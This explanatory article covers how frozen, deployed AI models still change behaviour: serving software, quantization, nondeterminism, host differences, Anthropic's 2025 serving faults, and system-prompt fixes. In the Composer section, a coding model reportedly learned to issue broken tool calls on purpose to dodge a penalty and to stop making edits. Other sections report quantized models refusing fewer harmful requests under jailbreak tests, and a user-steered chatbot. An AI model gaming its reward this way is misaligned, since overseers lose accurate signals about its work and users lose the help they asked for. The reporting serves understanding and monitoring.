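# Monitoring and updating deployed AI models that are not retrained

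## What stays fixed when a model is deployed

Most artificial intelligence (AI) models do not learn while people use them. A developer trains a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit the training data, then saves those numbers and deploys the model. This is true of the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and commonly of older predictive models, such as those hospitals use to estimate a patient's risk. The same numbers may stay in use for months or years. During that time, the answers people get can still change, and an answer that stays the same can become wrong. Operators monitor a model to notice when either happens. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "monitoring" for any kind of measurement of an AI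 system once it is at least partly in operation. Updating is what the operator does in response to the findings, often without retraining the model.

### One request, step by step

Suppose someone types "The dog chased" into a chatbot. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a column of numbers for each one. The model passes these columns through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies them by matrices, scores how relevant every earlier token is to the latest one, and blends the columns according to the scores. The last layer produces one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

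Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, works through the final step with a three-word vocabulary. The logits are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". Raising e to each logit gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11. Dividing these by their sum, 11.22, gives probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. The software picks one word at random using these probabilities, most likely "cat", appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next word.

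The matrices are the weights. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes a model as large sets of such numbers together with code that interprets them. Training adjusts the numbers and answering only uses them. The difference shows in the code. During training the software runs the same forward calculation on text whose continuation it already has, and adds up a loss,

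L(θ) = −Σ log p(next token | tokens so far; θ),

where θ stands for all the weights. The loss is large when the model gave the true next token a low probability. Two further commands follow: one works backwards through the layers to find which way each weight should move to reduce the loss, and the other moves the weights. In nanoGPT, a small open-source language model from which Krishnamurthy takes code excerpts, the function that generates text contains neither command. It computes logits, draws a token and appends it. Running a model this way is inference, and a million requests leave the weights exactly where the first one found them.

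During a conversation, the software caches two vectors, a key and a value, for every layer and every token so far, to avoid repeating work. In long conversations this cache can fill several gigabytes. The model uses its weights to compute the cached vectors, but the cache doesn't change the weights. When a conversation outgrows the context window, the stretch of text that the model can take into account at once, the earliest tokens lose their direct influence. Users may call this forgetting, but Krishnamurthy distinguishes it from the forgetting that training can cause, in which changes to the weights make the model lose an old skill.

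Memory features don't change a model's weights. A chatbot can greet a user by name because the name has been placed in its context. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a news article from early 2026, explains that Claude's record of past chats is stored in a separate database, which the model can consult much as it would an attached file. Praising the model for a good answer doesn't change its weights either.

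### What the weights leave open

All this fits into one line of notation:

y ~ p(y | x, c; θ, s)

The answer y is drawn at random from a probability distribution that depends on the user's input (x); the instructions, retrieved text and memory that accompany it (c); the weights (θ); and the serving software and its settings (s). One such setting is temperature. The software divides the logits by the temperature before computing probabilities, so a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "cat" from 0.66 to about 0.86, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to about 0.50. (Krishnamurthy gives 0.90 and 0.46, which don't match the calculation.) The weights are the same in all three cases. Numerical precision, the grouping of requests into batches, and filters are also part of s. A filter that blocks a draft answer changes what the user receives.

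Fixing θ therefore leaves s, c and x free to change. The facts against which people judge y can also change, although they don't appear in the expression. For example, someone might ask a frozen model who governs a country, once before an election and once after. If s, c and x are the same both times, the distribution of answers is identical, but the answer that was right before the election may be wrong after it.

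The training pipeline is the data, code and computation that produce a set of weights. A snapshot is one saved set of weights, released under a version name. A model is frozen if its weights do not change while it is in use. The served system is everything used to answer a request: the snapshot in the numerical format it runs in, the serving software, settings, instructions, tools and filters. People who say that "the model" has changed usually mean the served system, because that is all they can access.

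Providers draw the same distinction. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that each model ID, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, refers to one fixed snapshot, and that a new version always gets a new ID. For some earlier models, Anthropic also offered aliases, short names that point to the most recent dated snapshot, so the weights behind a program that calls an alias can change without any edit to its code. Under a fixed ID, Anthropic guarantees θ but only part of s, because it reserves the right to change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic. It acknowledges that these changes occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour.

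Many conversations with a deployed model are used to train later snapshots, but they do not change the deployed snapshot itself. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT improves through further training on users' conversations unless they opt out, while data from business customers and the API is excluded by default.

### Why providers freeze models

Models are kept fixed mainly so that test results still describe the model people are using. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual sequence for a language model as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. If the developer ships the model that evaluators examined, their report describes what users get. If the model keeps learning after release, the report describes a model that no longer exists. *In-Cell Learning*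 (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that "loss of certification" is a bigger obstacle to letting a deployed model learn than computing time. Benchmark reports, adversarial reviews, integration tests and outside sign-offs all apply to the exact file that was released, so any ordinary update to the weights means redoing them. Medical regulation has worked similarly. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reported that AI devices on the US market were "locked", and that by November 2024 the Food and Drug Administration had authorised none that adapts in use.

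Test results for a frozen model still apply after deployment because the model has not changed, but they may not cover what users will do with it. Rao and colleagues point out that evaluators mostly work in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and that the same model can respond differently to the same input.

Fixed weights also make it quicker to find the cause of a fault. An engineer can load the same snapshot with the same input and settings and check whether the error recurs. Anthropic advises customers who notice odd behaviour from a previously stable model ID that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. It can say so because the weights behind that ID have not changed. With a system that learns in use, the investigator must also ask whether the harm came from the original training, from something the system learned after deployment, or from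 both.

Microsoft launched Tay, an experimental chatbot that posted on Twitter, on 23 March 2016. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported that the company's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised two days later for Tay's "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets". Lee blamed a coordinated attack by some users within a day of the launch. Tay may have learned racism from users, as people often say, but PCWorld noted at the time that Lee had not explained how the attack worked. Many believed that users who typed "repeat after me" got Tay to adopt a phrase as well as echo it. If Tay only echoed the phrases, its weights need not have changed. The episode is poor evidence about what live updates do to weights, though it is a fair warning against letting strangers steer a public system.

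A model can be corrupted without an attack. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction. Users, most of whom have honest purposes, object when it refuses a request, and over thousands of exchanges it learns to refuse less often. The example is hypothetical, but a reward that captures only part of what the developer wants is a familiar problem.

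The last reason is forgetting. A neural network stores its skills in overlapping sets of weights, so an adjustment that fits new material can overwrite old material. Liu and colleagues measured this by teaching a language model several batches of facts in sequence. After five later updates, the model retained 19.3% of what it had learned from the first batch. Rehearsal, which mixes a sample of the earlier material into each new round, raised the figure to 84.8%. Even with rehearsal, the model recalled 31.0% of all 3,000 facts at the end of the sequence, compared with 61.2% when the researchers taught everything at once. Safety training is stored in the same weights, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that nothing protects it from being overwritten too.

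### Systems that keep learning

A frozen model can still be the worse choice where the world changes quickly and old data are too bulky to keep. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch, covering 25 product configurations over five years. New configurations kept entering production while the old ones stayed in operation, so a useful model had to learn the new configurations without forgetting the earlier ones. Continual learning methods, which update a model on new data while protecting what it learned earlier, cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the baselines. But most of the baselines named in the study also update the model, for example by plain fine-tuning (further training on new data alone). The result is therefore stronger evidence for updating a model carefully than for updating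 it instead of freezing it.

The best-documented commercial language model whose weights keep changing after deployment is Composer, Cursor's coding model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor serves a snapshot to users, collects billions of tokens from their interactions, and turns them into reward signals, which are numbers that score how well the model did. It then adjusts all the weights, runs the new version against its test suites, and deploys it if nothing has become markedly worse. An earlier Cursor model called Tab, which suggests code as the user types, had a shorter cycle. Cursor reported that it took 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a snapshot and gather the data for the next training step.

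Composer's weights do not change during use. Users get a rapid succession of frozen snapshots, each tested before release, so training and deployment remain separate. But a five-hour cycle leaves less time for checking, enough for an automated test suite but not for an outside review lasting weeks.

Live comparisons on Composer 1.5 showed modest improvements. The share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Training also went wrong twice. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which the model had issued an invalid command to a tool, so the model learned to issue broken commands deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a penalty. Later, because the reward penalised bad edits but not missing ones, the model increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of editing, until monitoring caught the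 decline in edits and staff changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test because they want their work done. This holds only to the extent that the reward measures what users want, which it did not do in either case.

A more ambitious proposal is to let a model learn on the job, as a new employee does. The writer and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that the lack of this ability was a major bottleneck to general intelligence, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed. AI companies spend heavily on training models in advance to use web browsers and spreadsheets. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that this effort is pointless if models will soon learn such skills on their own, and that if they will not, human-level AI is not close.

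One reply is that changing c can achieve what people want from changing θ. *When Memories Get Good* predicts that better note-taking and longer contexts will provide a serviceable kind of continual learning over 2026 and 2027 without changes to the weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning in the weights may be nearer than most people assume, and warns that much technical work on AI safety assumes frozen weights. Google researchers have proposed two designs in which some weights keep changing. Titans adds a small memory module to a frozen core, and the module updates its own weights when an input is surprising. Nested Learning combines fast-changing layers with slow ones. Bing Liu, the author of a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning was not a breakthrough and probably just made the model "forget a little bit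 less".

Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that a satisfying solution would come within 2026. In documentation recent enough to list Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic still promises fixed weights for every model ID.

Liu and colleagues tried to combine the benefits of keeping a model fixed and updating it. Their method starts from a quantized model, which stores each weight at low numerical precision, in this case as one of sixteen codes and a shared scale. Many slightly different values round to the same code, so the method adds new facts by changing each weight only within the range that rounds to its existing code. Rounding the updated weights therefore returns the released file exactly, and subtracting the update removes it. On published models, the method stored 83–99% of a set of real facts. But the updated model that answers requests is no longer the same function that passed the tests,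 and the researchers do not claim that the earlier validation still applies.

### Four ways a frozen model's results can change

For the great majority of deployed models, whose weights do stay put between releases, behaviour or accuracy can still change by four routes:

1. The provider changes the serving software, hardware or settings (s), and the same weights produce different outputs.
2. The provider or a business customer changes the instructions, retrieved text, memory, tools or filters around the model (c, and the part of s that screens requests and answers).
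3. The world changes, so that unfamiliar inputs arrive or answers that used to be right become wrong.
4. Users and attackers learn how the model responds and change what they send it (x).

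## How the same weights can give different outputs

A provider can change most of the steps between a saved snapshot and a reply without changing the weights. Engineers convert the snapshot into the file format their serving software reads, often at lower numerical precision, and compile it for a particular chip. The software splits the model across several chips. A router sends each request to one of many servers, which turns the conversation into tokens and processes it in a batch with other people's requests. The chips compute a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling routine draws one. Any of these steps can alter the reply. The effect is usually too small to notice, but faults in these steps have degraded services with millions of users.

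### From saved file to running model

Converting a model file to another format should change only its layout, but it can also lose information the model needs. Before software splits text into tokens, it applies a rule for separating words, spaces and punctuation. In 2024 the maintainers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, found that many older converted files lacked a record of the right rule. For those files, the software used a default rule that was nearly always wrong. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested 305 files from the official library of Ollama, a program that uses llama.cpp, and found that 26 still lacked the record. With the smallest of these models, 6 to 8% of a prompt's tokens came out differently. That model did badly on programming tasks, but the other 14 files without a record worked, so Patodiya did not reach a conclusion about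 the cause.

Many providers also quantize the model at this stage. Developers commonly release weights as 16-bit numbers, and rounding them to 4 bits shrinks the file to about a quarter. One common method takes the weights in groups of 64 and stores a lowest value b and a step size s for each group. Every weight w then becomes a whole number q from 0 to 15:

w ≈ b + s·q

If the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.30, the step is 0.60/15 = 0.04. A weight of 0.113 becomes q = 10, which stands for 0.10, so the rounding error is 0.013. Billions of these errors make the quantized model compute a slightly different function from the one the developer trained.

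Next, a compiler translates the model's operations into instructions for a particular chip. It may reorder operations, or run some at a different precision because the chip does that faster. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes a case on Google's TPU chips. Claude computed its next-token probabilities in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. The chip's vector processor works natively in 32 bits, and by default the compiler could move some operations to 32 bits.

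Two parts of a program can disagree about which token scores highest if one uses more precision than the other. Between 8 and 16, the numbers that bfloat16 can represent are 0.0625 apart (12, 12.0625, 12.125 and so on). Suppose "cat" scores 12.02 and "ball" scores 12.01. In bfloat16 both scores round to 12.0, so an operation working in bfloat16 must break the tie by some other rule, such as position in the list, and may put "ball" on top. A 32-bit operation on the same scores puts "cat" on top. Any later code that assumes the two operations agree can fail.

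The way a model is split across chips can also change its outputs. Claude is too large for one chip, so Anthropic spreads it over tens of chips or more. Each chip computes part of a sum, and the system adds the parts together. Changing the number of chips changes the parts, and therefore the rounding. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmarks, rates the effect as measurable but small.

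The inference engine, the software that loads and runs a model, combines many such choices. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) isolated the engine's effect by running five models on five engines and a reference implementation, with the same weights, GPU, precision and prompts, one request at a time. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5% on the reference implementation and 61.9% on Ollama, a gap of 16.6 points and the largest in the study. Three other engines came within 0.3 points of the reference on the same test, and for Qwen3 30B the best and worst engines differed by only 0.09 points.

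Total scores can be similar even when the answers differ, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Pape and colleagues traced the differences partly to engines' default settings for processing logits, which engineers can correct, and partly to speed optimisations that slightly change the computed values. The same DeepSeek model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round its refusals) varied by 8.9 percentage points depending on the engine.

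### Routing, temperature and top-p

A large provider runs many copies of a model, which may not be identical. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chip, Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and requires the implementations to give answers of the same quality. Some users suspect that providers send certain accounts to worse servers. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) tested this by putting the same 200 questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from three accounts, three times each, and found no statistically reliable difference in accuracy between accounts. The test could have missed a small difference, and it compared only accounts on the same plan.

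Once the server has a logit zᵢ for each token i, it converts the logits to probabilities with the temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Many providers then apply top-p sampling, which removes the long tail of unlikely tokens. The software sorts the tokens from most to least probable, p₍₁₎ ≥ p₍₂₎ ≥ …, and finds the smallest k for which

p₍₁₎ + p₍₂₎ + … + p₍ₖ₎ ≥ P.

It keeps those k tokens, sets the probabilities of the rest to zero and divides the kept probabilities by their sum. In the earlier example, "cat", "ball" and "car" had probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. With P = 0.9, "cat" and "ball" together reach 0.901, so the software drops "car" and rescales the others to 0.731 and 0.269. If rounding had lowered the sum to 0.899, the software would have kept "car" too. Anthropic typically sets P to 0.99 or 0.999, which excludes only very unlikely tokens. A simpler method,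 top-k sampling, keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens.

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead uses greedy decoding, which takes the token with the highest logit each time. A frozen model often still gives different replies to the same input, even though greedy decoding involves no random draw.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee one answer

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. They round the result of every addition to fit this format. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 = 1,234 rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 = 1,238 rounds to 1,240, so the sum depends on the order of addition. A language model adds up thousands of products for each entry in the matrices it computes, so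 changing the order can shift its logits slightly.

Engineers had commonly blamed differing outputs on the timing of parallel processors. A GPU runs many calculations at once, and if it adds results in the order they finish, the sum varies from run to run. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives this explanation. A few months later, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* quoted it and argued that it misses the main cause. The company multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got identical results every time. It also points out that ordinary inference rarely uses operations that add numbers in order of arrival.

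One explanation is batch size. When a server has many requests to process together, each core of the chip can compute a whole sum by itself. When it has only a few, some cores would be idle, so the software divides each sum among several cores and adds the partial results at the end. The order of additions therefore depends on how many requests share the batch. Repeating the whole batch exactly would produce the same replies, but a user controls only one request in it and can't predict how many other people will be using the server.

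Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, but each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so replies that differ by one word can then diverge much further.

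The remedy is to keep the order of additions the same whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote three operations to do this: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (the step that scores how relevant earlier tokens are). For attention, it fixed the size of each piece of work instead of the number of pieces, so a run of 1,000 cached tokens always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. All 1,000 Feynman replies were then identical. The new operations were slower. A test workload on a smaller model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version and 42 seconds after some tuning. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced that the SGLang engine had adopted the approach. The guarantee covers only one combination of hardware and software, since a different GPU or a new library version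 can change the arithmetic.

Yuan and colleagues disagree about the mechanism, but their measurements show how much such differences can change test scores. They ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. In bfloat16, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long chains of reasoning, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. The competition has only 30 questions, so each answer changes the score by 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation was about one point.

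Yuan and colleagues found the point where two replies to the same question diverged. In one configuration, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. Long reasoning contains many such near-ties, and a single early reversal can change the rest of the reply. Computing in 32-bit precision removed almost all the variation, and the researchers built a version that stores the weights in 16 bits to save memory but does the arithmetic in 32.

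### Three faults in Claude's serving software

Small numerical differences are normal when serving a model, but in August and early September 2025 Anthropic had three infrastructure faults at once. Users began reporting poor replies in early August, and the company could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual feedback. It opened an investigation late in the month. In its postmortem, Anthropic attributed the problems to infrastructure faults alone and said that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

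The earliest fault was in routing. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for an upcoming version of the service with a context window of one million tokens. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too, so some people had problems for a whole session while others noticed nothing. Misrouting was much rarer on other companies' clouds, with a peak of 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out on its own platforms and Google's cloud by 16 September. The Bedrock rollout was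 still in progress when Anthropic published the postmortem.

A second problem began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its TPU servers. A speed optimisation occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A few people who asked questions in English found a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some programmers received code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change.

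The compiler fault took the longest to understand because an earlier workaround had hidden it. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers had noticed that the software on TPUs sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and they added the workaround to fix this. The cause turned out to be the mismatch between bfloat16 and 32-bit operations described above.

In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th), the engineers deployed a rewrite of the sampling code that dealt with the mismatch, and removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. The workaround had also been hiding a separate error in "approximate top-k", a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. The method can be inexact about unlikely tokens because mistakes there do little harm. But for certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong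 results and could drop the most probable token.

Whether the error appeared depended on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it and whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It also reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September after users reported matching symptoms, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it never reproduced the fault in that model.

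Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers, and canary releases, in which a small group receives a change before everyone else. These did not catch the faults. The benchmark results were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the scores did not reflect what users were seeing. Canary releases are poor at catching rare faults. At a rate of 0.8%, about eight in a thousand requests are misrouted, and the misrouting became severe only after an apparently unrelated change.

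Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits when its engineers may read users' conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often lacked the examples needed to reproduce a fault. The three faults also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and the reports pointed to no single cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to the load-balancing change made that day.

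Afterwards Anthropic developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and committed to running quality tests continuously on its live systems. It added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process and began work on tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy. It also replaced approximate top-k with an exact method and standardised more operations on 32-bit precision, which made the system slightly slower. This repair also changed the system's outputs slightly, because tokens near the top-p threshold may now be included where they were previously excluded, or the reverse. Anthropic warned that a few customers might want to adjust their settings.

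### What quantization does to accuracy and refusals

Unlike Anthropic's faults, which were accidents, quantization deliberately reduces precision to save memory and increase speed. At moderate precision, the loss of accuracy is often small. Patodiya classed 271 of the 305 Ollama files as healthy, meaning that they scored at least 60% as well as high-precision versions of the same model on 15 programming tasks. This threshold is low, but nearly all the files that could be fairly compared met it. Of the seven files that failed outright, six solved none of 164 programming tasks and the seventh solved six, although all seven still produced text at normal speed. All were models with four billion parameters or fewer, stored at roughly two or three bits per weight.

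Patodiya then rebuilt five of the failed files from the original weights and got exactly the same numbers, so the recipe had produced useless models and no one had corrupted the files. A better recipe rescued some of them. It uses sample text to measure which weights matter most to the model's calculations, then rounds those more carefully. It raised Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's score from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks at three levels of compression. The plain recipe had worked on the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, so knowing the recipe alone isn't enough to predict a failure.

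A quantized model can also keep its general ability but refuse fewer harmful requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and numerical format. In nine of them, a measure of text quality improved or stayed within two points of the original, while refusals fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The worst case was a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B made with GPTQ. Its quality score rose by 8.5 points as its refusals fell by 68, so someone who checked only quality would have approved it. No format with about five to eight bits per weight changed the refusal rate by more than three points.

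The direction of the change isn't consistent either. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested three models of three to four billion parameters. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of a set of jailbreak prompts in its original form and 34.8% at 4 bits. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. When Kaya supplied the first words of a compliant reply, Qwen2.5-3B continued with harmful content more often at 4 bits (24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%), according to an automated judge. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change.

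Kadadekar had found that 4-bit versions of Llama 3.2 3B refused harmful requests 21 to 23 points *less* often. The two studies used different prompts and different rounding methods, and one of Kaya's experiments suggests that the rounding matters a good deal. For each of the two models that had shifted, Kaya took the rounding errors from quantization, altered them, and added them to the original weights. Shuffling the errors, or replacing them with random noise of the same size, had an average effect close to zero. Reversing their sign pushed behaviour in the opposite direction, and halving them still cut Llama's compliance by 5.8 points. So the shift depends on the particular pattern of errors, and the number of bits doesn't predict it well. Kaya found no shift in the models tested at 8 bits or in Q4_K_M, a widely used format with about five bits per weight.

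A single prompt that a quantized model answers and the original refused is weak evidence of damage. Kaya's 8-bit versions changed the judge's verdict on 3 to 10% of prompts when Kaya supplied the opening of the reply, but about as many verdicts changed in each direction, and the overall rate held steady. The evidence on refusals is also limited to models with about seven billion parameters or fewer, which are far smaller than the leading hosted systems.

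### The same open weights at different hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with enough hardware can sell access to it. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, counted 23 hosts offering DeepSeek-V3 or R1 in the last quarter of 2025. Prices stayed fairly close to the developer's own, but speed, error handling and the length of text a host would accept varied more widely. (The researchers work for a company that measures and routes between such services.)

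Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, through a range of hosts, and concluded that the choice of host was the biggest source of variation in scores. Some hosts returned empty replies or cut replies short, and others allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. When requests for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b went through the reseller OpenRouter, Amazon Bedrock did not receive the setting for how much the model should reason, so low, medium and high effort gave the same performance. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers, so part of the variation reflects unreliable service more than worse replies. It also found that hosts were noticeably worse at serving a newer model, GLM-4.6, than the established Qwen3, which fits a pattern of early bugs that hosts later fix.

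The post *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, by ndurner, reports similar measurements of gpt-oss-120b by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Bedrock scored 6.3 points below the leading host on GPQA Diamond, though ndurner adds that later scores were higher. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, concluded in August 2025 that even knowing which quantization a host uses may not be enough to predict performance.

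The most detailed public comparison comes from Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and looks at tool calls, the structured messages with which a model asks other software to run a search or some other action. One measure is the share of calls that follow the required format. Another is how closely the host's decisions to call a tool match those of Moonshot's own service, using the F1 score:

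F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made, and recall is the share of Moonshot's tool calls that the host made. Because sampling is random, even Moonshot's service matches itself only about 84% of the time on this score, so the company accepts anything above 80%. These are some of its results for Kimi K2 0905 on 15 November 2025:

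| Service | Tool calls | Correctly formatted | F1 match with Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | reference |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% | at least 80% |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% | at least 80% |
| Chutes | 1,271 | 96.7% | at least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72.0% | at least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

Moonshot itself sells access to the model, so it has an interest in such comparisons, but several competitors matched its perfect formatting. When a host did worse, the weights were not necessarily the cause. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran the same test on the vLLM engine and at first got 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's service. For security reasons, vLLM had discarded an unrecognised instruction, so the prompt lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the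 model continued the conversation as plain text. vLLM also converted an empty message into a list, which put brackets and quotation marks in the prompt, and it rejected some usable tool calls because their identifiers had a slightly unusual form.

After repairs to the prompt template, valid calls rose to 1,007 out of 1,325. Some of the remaining failures were calls to tools not listed in the request. Moonshot prevents these with an extra component, the Enforcer, which stops the model from generating the name of any tool that isn't available. Moonshot's 100% score is therefore for the weights and the Enforcer together.

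By April 2026, Moonshot had widened the test. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that many complaints about low benchmark scores came from wrong sampling settings, so the company's own service now requires a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons before answering. The new verifier first checks that a host applies such settings. It also includes a long mathematics test, because cache faults and quantization damage may not appear in short replies.

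Differences between hosts may do the most harm on long tasks. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used a statistical test to measure how far seven hosted versions of DeepSeek models departed from a trusted reference. The size of this departure had little detectable relation to accuracy on GPQA Diamond. On Terminal-Bench, where a model must complete long jobs at a computer's command line, pronounced departures in individual runs coincided with lower pass rates. Seven services are a small sample, and timeouts or rate limits could also cause failures. But the link is plausible, because a longer job is more likely to include a bad reply. If 1% of replies are bad, and bad replies occur independently, a job that needs 200 replies has an 87% chance of including at least one.

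## Changing a deployed model's behaviour without retraining

Providers also change a frozen model's behaviour on purpose. Their options range from rewriting the text the model reads before each request, which takes minutes, to altering some of the weights, which produces a new model that needs new tests. Changes further from the weights are usually quicker to ship and easier to undo, but they leave the model's underlying tendencies in place, so an unwanted behaviour returns wherever the correction is missing.

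### System prompts

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the provider places before the user's text. The model processes it with every request, so an edit takes effect once the servers load the new wording, and restoring the old wording reverses the change.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, shows that a system prompt can substantially change a model's behaviour. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model responded appropriately throughout in 58% (±14 points) of cases without a system prompt, and in 96% (±6) with a near-final version of the prompt for claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The prompt's new instructions also made the model less likely to do two things reviewers had noticed, which were suggesting substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin in red marker, and naming diagnoses the user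 had not mentioned. A prompt can also correct outdated information. The claude.ai prompt directs people with eating disorders to a working helpline, while the model without it may still name one that has closed.

The instructions were less effective at stopping the model from agreeing that self-harm is an effective way to cope, and Anthropic is considering fixing this when it trains later models. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.01% to 0.49%. On long child-safety conversations, an older model, Sonnet 4.6, scored 85% with the claude.ai prompt and 92% without a prompt. Companies that use the models through the API do not get the claude.ai prompt, so Anthropic encourages them to write comparable safeguards.

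OpenAI used a prompt to suppress a habit it had accidentally trained into its models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often after the launch of GPT-5.1. Staff traced this to a reward signal that favoured metaphors about creatures. They had meant the reward to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies and 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", but the habit had also spread to replies without that personality. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but only after GPT-5.5 had started training. For that model, OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt in Codex, its programming tool. It also published a command that removes the instruction.

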